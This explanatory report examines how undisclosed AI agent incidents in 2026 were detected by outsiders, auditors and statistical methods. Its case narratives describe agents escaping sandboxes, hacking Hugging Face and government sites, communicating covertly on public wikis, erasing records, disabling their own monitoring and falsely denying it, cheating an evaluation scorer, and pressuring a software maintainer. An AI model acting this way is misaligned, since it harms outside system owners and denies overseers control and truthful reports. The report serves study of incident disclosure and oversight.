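Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud than other companies. Investigators had caught both groups at about the same rate in 1998–2000, though a lenient auditor might have let more fraud go unnoticed. Scores that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts, whether or not anyone has caught it, are stronger evidence, and they weren't higher for Andersen's clients either. From 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded, the two groups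 again did not differ significantly.

The one-third figure is about fraud and shouldn't be applied to AI, but the method could be. The method requires scrutiny to increase for some cases and not others, for reasons unrelated to how many incidents they contain. For AI, the cases could be evaluation runs instead of companies. If a developer normally discloses four incidents per 100,000 runs, and a full review of 100,000 randomly chosen runs finds 12, the developer would be disclosing one-third of its incidents.

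A company that leaves eight incidents unreported isn't necessarily withholding them, so reviewers would also have to check whether staff had flagged each one. If staff had flagged three of the eight, the company would have withheld those three and failed to notice the other five.

### Estimating hidden incidents from two lists

Another method needs no scandal or special access, only two incomplete lists. Biologists use a version of it, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals.

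Suppose website owners find 60 incidents in their own server logs during a year, developers' employees confidentially report 40, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The website owners found 12 of the employees' 40 incidents, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, their 60 implies a total of 200. In general,

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

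The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither.

This works only if an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. That assumption may well fail, because both website owners and employees are more likely to notice spectacular incidents. Suppose the true total is still 200, with 50 spectacular incidents and 150 obscure ones.

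| | True number | Website owners find | Employees report | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Obscure | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 150 |
| All together | 200 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 133 |

The lists are as long as before, but their overlap has grown from 12 to 18, which lowers the estimated total to 133. The estimate of hidden incidents is now 51, but the true number is 118. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, but in practice investigators may not know which differences matter. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) notes that nobody can verify from the two lists alone that they are independent.

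Counts of killings by US police show how large the error can be. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used two lists to estimate that police committed about 7,427 homicides over eight years. Lum and Ball argued in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015) that such lists are more likely to include well-known victims and killings in front of witnesses, especially when the killers have reason to conceal what they did. They used experience from five other countries to judge how strongly the lists might depend on each other, and estimated that the Bureau's figure missed about a quarter of the deaths, according to *That Higher Count Of Police Killings* (2015) by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The group normally uses three or more lists, which give more information about how they are related.

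Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees report only incidents that aren't already public, the overlap shrinks. With six incidents on both lists instead of 12, the estimate doubles to 400. The overlap also shrinks if investigators don't recognize that two differently worded reports describe the same event, which is a risk when databases combine several events under a single title.

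The overlap between existing AI incident databases is a poor basis for estimating how many incidents stay hidden, because the databases draw on much of the same press coverage. A developer's own disclosures and a news database are also a bad pair, since a company's announcement often causes the news story. Website logs and confidential staff reports would be better because neither depends on the other. But if an agent misbehaves inside a sandbox and nobody at the developer notices, the incident can't appear in either source, and an estimate based on their overlap won't include it.

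## What did outsiders uncover about AI agent incidents in 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped their sandboxes and left traces on other people's systems, including a programmers' wiki and government servers. Between July and October, volunteer researchers, reporters and the owners of those systems used the traces to reconstruct incidents that OpenAI had missed or not made public.

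### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face discovered the breach of its own systems and contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch. On July 16, it announced that an AI agent had broken in. It could tell from its records what the agent had done, but not who was running it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), a security alert on July 19 led the company to its own agents' activity, and it connected that activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day. It disclosed its role publicly on July 21. The attribution isn't in doubt, because both companies had records and OpenAI admitted responsibility.

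OpenAI's first statement left out a lot. AI executives asked for more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. In a July 28 update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and "a few accounts" during other evaluations, but it didn't name the services. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified the cloud company Modal as another business caught up in the attack. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left an opening and that Modal's own platform was unharmed.

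The August 26 technical report admitted several things that outsiders could hardly have discovered from public evidence. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led responders to similar behavior, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw the next day and restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. By July 8, agents were back on the internet. The report also revealed that an agent had used someone's exposed Hugging Face login token as early as May 13, two months before the breach.

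OpenAI deserves credit for these admissions, though by August it had less to lose by making them, because the breach was already public and outside advisers, including METR (2026) and Redwood Research, had been examining the company's data.

OpenAI didn't notice the breach until July 19, and it then disclosed it quickly. It is harder to tell whether the company concealed the warning signs in May and June. Some staff knew about them, but OpenAI says its leaders didn't understand what they meant. If that's true, the company probably never decided to hide them.

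### How researchers found the German wiki

The next incident came to light without help from OpenAI. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, as part of the search, they asked OpenAI's Sol model where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. They found one on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers.

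The timeline below combines the dates given by Mowshowitz and by the software developer Simon Willison.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| June 16–22 | Agents make about 13,000 edits |
| June 21–22 | Visitors from OpenAI internet addresses appear, and the activity stops |
| July 1–2 | Agents return for a last burst of edits |
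| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its Hugging Face report, which doesn't mention the wiki |
| August 31 | OpenAI replies to a letter from Congress, again without mentioning it |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish the story |

The researchers had the wiki's public edit history and public server logs, neither of which OpenAI controlled. Agents using 3,700 different names posted about 18,000 messages over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The researchers published the data with a tool for exploring it, so others could check their work.

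Several clues pointed to OpenAI. In the Reuters story *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported that about half the agents had chosen names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both clues are weak evidence, because anyone can type a name and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The repeated visits from OpenAI's own addresses were stronger evidence. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* also reported related traffic from the service ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident.

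Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI denied that they did.

### Did OpenAI conceal the wiki incident?

OpenAI knew about the wiki before the story broke. On September 5, it said it had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This was therefore at least a case of non-disclosure.

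It's less clear how long OpenAI had known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Based on the visits on June 21 and 22, Mowshowitz believes OpenAI knew before that breach. If so, the company said nothing for about ten weeks, and Von Arx doubts the breach would have happened if it had disclosed the incident.

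The timing of those visits is suggestive, but someone at OpenAI could have opened the pages without telling anyone responsible for incidents. Something similar happened in May, when a team saw the internal message board but the news didn't reach the right leaders. The agents' task may also have ended on schedule, since their return on July 1 would be a little odd if OpenAI had deliberately shut them down a week before.

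OpenAI's silence counts as concealment only if the company also took a step that kept others from finding out. One candidate is its August 26 report, which left out the wiki activity. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, the subject of the report, and didn't belong in it. Mowshowitz considers the wiki an important omission because the agents there were doing harmless web searches rather than hacking tests. He also objects that the outside investigators' review started on June 26, four days after the wiki went quiet.

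In its August 26 account, OpenAI mentioned "rare cases" in which agents had found unapproved ways to communicate during training. It illustrated them with a hypothetical example of messages stored on a shared index page, but did not disclose that agents had communicated this way on a real website with a moderator. This omission is closer to non-disclosure than to concealment, because OpenAI did not present the account as covering everything its agents had done.

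More seriously, four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. If lawyers narrowed the inquiry so that less would come out, that was concealment, but they could have had a more ordinary reason, such as wanting to finish the Hugging Face investigation first. The public evidence consists of anonymous accounts and a denial, which isn't enough to establish whether there was concealment.

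Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's reply to Congress a cover-up, arguing that question 13 of the letter clearly asked about incidents like this one. Whether that term is fair depends largely on how OpenAI answered. Representative Pat Ryan complained that the company had refused to say whether it knew of other cases. An open refusal is different from a misleading answer, because the person asking knows that something may be missing and can keep pressing. The term is fair if OpenAI instead implied that there was nothing more to report and the people who wrote the reply knew about the wiki.

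Politicians kept pressing. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that Ryan had promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. New York state assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting.

### The search spreads

Other investigators learned from the wiki what to look for. Within days, they were searching the web for the same strings of text, usernames and obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new sites. By September 9, six sets of investigators had each found traces on at least ten sites, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One of these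 sites was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, and OpenAI didn't say how many sites there were. The overlap between the lists couldn't reveal the true total either, because the investigators were all following leads from the same wiki.

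The first discovery made outsiders more likely to detect every similar incident that OpenAI hadn't yet disclosed. Before September, an outsider had to recognize the agents' activity without knowing what it looked like. Afterwards, anyone could search elsewhere for phrases from the wiki.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce found other evidence in urlquery's records. Urlquery is a security service that opens a web link for the user and keeps a record of the visit, and the agents had sent requests through it. Many of the records are public. On September 23, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published tens of thousands of them in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The records showed agents trying to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25–26, the statistics site Data USA on May 28, and the Australian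 Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20–21. None of the attempts appeared to succeed. Cable and colleagues couldn't rule out success elsewhere, because they couldn't see urlquery's private records.

They were careful about who was responsible, and their confidence varied from one finding to another.

| Finding | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute | Strong: targets, methods and timing match the wiki agents, which OpenAI has confirmed were its own |
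| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | Weaker: no direct link to the wiki agents |
| Similar activity from March 6 | Fairly strong: the same technique later appears in thousands of requests, which collapsed on the day the wiki went quiet |
| Simpler activity in November 2025 | Weak: similar sources, but perhaps not the same agents |

The records also showed similar activity as late as September 16. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on August 18, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. If the agents were OpenAI's, either the controls had gaps or the company didn't know how far the problem extended.

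On September 25, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was still reviewing a similar case at the Department of Education. According to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*, these incidents had reportedly happened without OpenAI's knowledge, and Transluce's researchers were the first to reveal them. On September 30, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added a failed attempt on Canada's national library and archives, drawing on a Portuguese web archive as well as urlquery. The researchers had found no case in which agents obtained non-public information.

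The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security went further on October 1, on thinner evidence, reporting that OpenAI's agents had used improper methods to collect data from 55 organizations' websites between March and September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also relied only on public data, and its investigation took 48 hours, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, noted that no outside experts had confirmed the findings and that Asymmetric gave little detail on how it reached them. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

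Asymmetric also found that agents had erased records or made them inaccessible, so it couldn't establish whether the agents had reached anything sensitive. Nor could it tell whether they meant to hide their tracks or were working around the limits of a test, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. This isn't concealment by OpenAI, since an agent that deletes a record during its task can leave its developer as ignorant as everyone else. But it makes outside evidence less dependable, because the third party's copy may disappear too.

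Another website owner came forward a few days later, on October 5. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation discovered this itself, from the extra work the agents caused.

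### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

Apart from the Hugging Face incident, the most serious case became public in a different way. On June 18, an OpenAI agent gained access to a Services Australia portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent reached non-public files. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the portal held no individual medical information and that the main Medicare systems were unaffected. Nolan reports that the agent also gained write access to file servers.

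Smalley writes that OpenAI learned of this in mid-August. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 23, and OpenAI acknowledged its role the same day and apologized to the government on September 28. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

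OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for about eight of the 12 weeks before it told the agency, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for nearly four weeks without telling the agency, which owned the breached system. The usual reasons for discretion don't justify that non-disclosure.

OpenAI may have spent some of those four weeks working out what its agent had done, but its public statements from that period look poor in hindsight. On September 9, the day before it contacted Services Australia, it told Reuters that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That was probably true, since the Australian breach was smaller. But the statement only ruled out incidents as bad as the worst one already known, and readers could not have guessed that it could be true despite a breach of a government system. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI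 meant to mislead.

Outsiders did little to uncover the Services Australia breach. Transluce's report came out on the day of Albanese's announcement, but it described an attempted hack of a different Australian agency. Services Australia presumably had its own server logs, but nothing suggests that it had noticed the intruder before OpenAI contacted it. Records outside a developer's control make detection more likely only if someone examines them. The government also waited 13 days to disclose the breach, so OpenAI wasn't the only party with a reason to delay.

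### OpenAI's explanation and its new practice

OpenAI has a coherent explanation for treating the wiki and Hugging Face incidents differently. It classed the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because its models had compromised two companies' systems, and it followed its usual process for such incidents. It classed the wiki incident as misalignment, its term for a model behaving in ways nobody intended. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI pointed to earlier examples of misalignment in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also said neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or deployment.

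There was indeed no industry standard for disclosure, which is a reasonable excuse for not issuing a press release about every misbehaving agent. The excuse is weaker where outsiders were affected, since a company doesn't need a standard to tell a moderator that the agents flooding a website are its own. OpenAI conceded that the line between misalignment and security was becoming harder to draw, and said it was still notifying parties affected in less significant ways.

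The volume of evidence was also a problem. On September 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. He said it was working through petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of agent logs and dealing with the most severe cases first. He added that when agents had found weaknesses in other organizations' systems, those organizations should decide whether to disclose them.

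OpenAI's new framework for disclosing such cases followed in September. By October 16, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

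The table sorts the main episodes by what OpenAI knew. In several cases the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Episode | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal message board | Late May, by one team | August 26 | Undecided between a failure to pass on warnings and non-disclosure |
| Hugging Face breach | July 19–20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Not noticed, then disclosed |
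| German wiki | Weeks before September 4, perhaps in June | September 4 | Not disclosed; concealment alleged but unproven |
| Medicare portal | Mid-August | September 23 | Not noticed for about eight weeks, then not disclosed to the owner for nearly four |
| Data USA and the Australian health institute | Unclear | September 23 | Undecided between not noticed and not disclosed |
| US government sites | Reportedly after Transluce's research | September 25 | Apparently not noticed |
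| Asymmetric's 55 sites | Unclear | October 1 | Undecided; the attribution is also less certain |

No episode is a proven case of concealment. The wiki incident comes closest. The reply to Congress and OpenAI's internal messages about how widely to investigate could show whether it was concealment. Several other cases look more like failures to notice.

### When the tester also has the logs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs during its own evaluations. An agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agents had internet access, some normal safety controls were off, and nobody identified any real-world harm.

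In a July test run by the institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute examined the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither organization could have counted on keeping the episode quiet, even though the institute's own test had allowed an agent to act on an outsider's project, because the other also knew about it.

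Because the institute ran the tests, it could also report the share of runs that went wrong, about 8%. The searches for OpenAI's agents produced no comparable rate, so the 23 affected websites could have come from a tiny share of OpenAI's runs or a large one. But the UK figures don't show that OpenAI's model is safer than Anthropic's unless we know how many of the 122 runs each model had.

Anthropic had been publishing incidents before the summer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. It also includes two cases that companies shared anonymously in an assessment from February to March 2026. The list includes only incidents that the source described in enough detail, so Anthropic's number is higher at least partly because it documented more.

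Anthropic also had an incident similar to OpenAI's. Rebholz's *Rogue Agents* describes how a misconfigured evaluation environment gave Anthropic's models internet access, which led to hacking. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all reported similar incidents since the one involving Hugging Face. These companies may have had other incidents they didn't report, and volunteers seem to have spent far more time looking for OpenAI's agents than for any other company's.

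### Did the pressure change what OpenAI disclosed?

OpenAI disclosed more after September 4 than before. In the six weeks after the Hugging Face breach, it published an announcement, updates and a long technical report, nearly all about that breach. It mentioned a few accounts that agents had entered in other evaluations, but without details that would identify them. In the six weeks after the wiki story, it acknowledged the wiki, notified Australia, confirmed attempts on US government sites, adopted a disclosure framework and built up its list of 19 cases.

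A sudden rise in misbehavior can't explain the increase, because most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. When the wiki story came out, OpenAI either knew about some of them and hadn't disclosed them, or hadn't yet found them.

It's harder to say how much of the change was due to outside pressure. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity since July and had promised on July 28 to keep notifying the owners of affected services. Some of the autumn's disclosures might have appeared on the same dates even if no one had looked at DseWiki. For example, the notice to Australia came six days after the Reuters story. The story may have prompted the notice, or a review that had found the breach in mid-August may simply have reached the point of contacting the owner.

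In other cases, outsiders disclosed incidents before the company did. OpenAI confirmed the attempts on US government sites after Transluce's researchers had found them, when denying them would have been riskier than admitting them. Such a confirmation doesn't necessarily mean a company is more willing to disclose incidents that outsiders haven't found.

Disclosure may also have become less damaging for OpenAI, because another incident stood out less once Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported their own. Politicians were also talking about hearings and mandatory reporting, so a voluntary framework could have been an attempt to show that new laws weren't necessary. That would also be a response to pressure, but more to the threat of legislation than to the risk of discovery.

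The best test of whether OpenAI had become more open is how it handled incidents that left no trace outside the company. In two such cases, agents weakened its monitoring. No volunteer could have found these cases on a wiki, but OpenAI published them and admitted that it couldn't fully explain them. This is evidence of a change, although two cases aren't enough to show how many others it withheld. Internal incidents were also more likely to be exposed than before. Several people familiar with events inside OpenAI had already talked to Reuters about the wiki and the argument over how far to investigate.

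## What can invited auditors and employees reveal?

Only employees and invited auditors who can see a developer's internal records can find incidents that leave no public trace. But if they embarrass the developer, an auditor may not be invited back and an employee may lose their job.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outsiders work from its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days on the company's premises between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it gave the team free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

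The team received the contents of the agents' main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. Some of the agents' records were unreliable. The team's three members couldn't read that much text in six days, so they had AI agents read most of it, and those agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to catch.

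The investigation covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. Several other subjects were out of scope:

- whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
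- how OpenAI had run its own investigation, and what it planned to fix

The last exclusion matters most for concealment, because nobody had asked the team to find out what OpenAI's staff knew and told one another. That information is needed to tell whether the company overlooked the warning signs in May and June or understood them and kept quiet.

They learned a lot despite their limits. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their hacking test, and less to steal the answers. According to the test's creators, 30–40% of its target programs couldn't be hacked in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment.

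OpenAI published its own report on the same day and based it partly on this work, so it's hard to tell which of these findings would have come out anyway. OpenAI had called unapproved communication between agents during training "rare". Wijk and colleagues went beyond the company's account, reporting in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency, since at least May, for the models to improvise message boards. Both descriptions could be true, since a habit can be widespread among models and still affect few runs, but the footnote would have given readers more reason to look for other boards. METR had proposed a month earlier that investigators of such incidents ask about wider patterns. This team could not ask about them, and the story of the German wiki broke nine days after its report.

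### Who set the terms?

OpenAI chose the dates and said it started with June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that later hosted the message board. The team had no mandate to check this. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from over 100 in their private report, and removed some details of how the company had trained and used the main model. The team also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

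Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except what the report points out.

OpenAI, however, had planned a single two-day visit and then invited the team back twice. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of particular steps in the attack, which could easily have missed agents that behaved differently. The team questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, and after a second visit they noted that it was still incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

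The team then tested the new set by choosing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had withheld transcripts accounting for a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 searches would have failed. Auditors could use this check elsewhere, because a company that wants to hide an event has to find and remove every mention of it across its records.

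The return visits are good evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide what its agents did in the week of the attack. They are weaker evidence about incidents that nobody outside the company had heard of. The breach was already public and Hugging Face had its own records, so sharing misleading transcripts would have been risky, and sharing a fuller set did the company little harm.

### Four levels of assurance

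Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which help judge how much an audit like this can establish. The levels depend on how much an auditor can see, for how long, and how much the auditor has to trust the company. The last column of the table is an inference about what each level would mean for an incident the developer leaves out.

| Level | Kind of audit | Would it reveal an omitted incident? |
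|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short audit of particular systems, with limited access to non-public information | Only if the developer's own material points to it |
| 2 | A longer audit with broader access to records and staff | Possibly, if the developer hasn't worked hard to hide it |
| 3 | Deep, lasting access, with little need to take the company's word | Probably, unless the company mounts a serious deception |
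| 4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company | Yes, if any system recorded it |

The investigation at OpenAI was closest to level one on the scale because of its length, its fixed questions and its reliance on data that OpenAI selected, although its transcripts were unusually detailed. It was enough to explain a known incident, but only level four, which wasn't yet feasible in January 2026, would reliably expose an incident that the developer had deliberately left out.

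Auditors can miss incidents even when a developer is honest and opens its records. Suppose a developer has run 100,000 evaluations and 12 of them contain an undisclosed incident. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs chosen at random has about an 11% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. Software can search far more runs, but the auditor has to know what to search for. An employee who tells the auditor which week to look at can help more than another month of access would.

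Auditors can also test whether the developer would notice an incident. METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Such tests can reduce the number of incidents a developer misses, but they can't show what it does about the ones it finds.

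### When an auditor contradicts its host

METR, an invited auditor, disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speedup isn't a safety incident, but it is something only the company could measure.

In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic still gave METR much more information that summer. One case doesn't prove that auditors can criticize developers safely, but it is evidence against the fear that a single bad review ends the relationship.

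*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training from August 12 to October 29. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic declined a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast, and it thought AI itself had probably caused most of the increase.

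This went further than Anthropic had gone in public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers couldn't have known how close that estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* recounts that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

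METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The review may have hastened that statement, although Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis.

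METR could therefore publish a conclusion Anthropic had not reached, but it couldn't show readers most of its reasons. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR explains that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

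In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason for redaction in this case, because METR was warning about the danger of speed. It would seldom justify hiding a safety incident, because a company can admit that its agents entered someone else's server without explaining how it trained them.

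METR did have one useful right, to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had stated that the companies removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. Readers of the November assessment could see how the situation differed this time.

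The same right could make it harder to keep an incident out of an audit report. Without it, a report that omits an incident looks just like a report on a company that had none. If the auditor can say that the company removed an important finding, customers, journalists and legislators know to ask about it. Mowshowitz has already suggested that Congress subpoena the unredacted report. But the right helps only with incidents the auditor has seen, so a company that wants to hide one would do better to keep the auditor from seeing it.

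### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with private negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

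The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred evaluators working inside one developer from working at another at the same time. That sounds reasonable for a short period, though it could be a problem in a field with so few qualified people. Another proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, which would make it much harder for a worried engineer to speak to an evaluator.

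Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it kept the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only its usual right to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

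Anthropic published its terms later in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. The company is also developing three tiers for evaluators.

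| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

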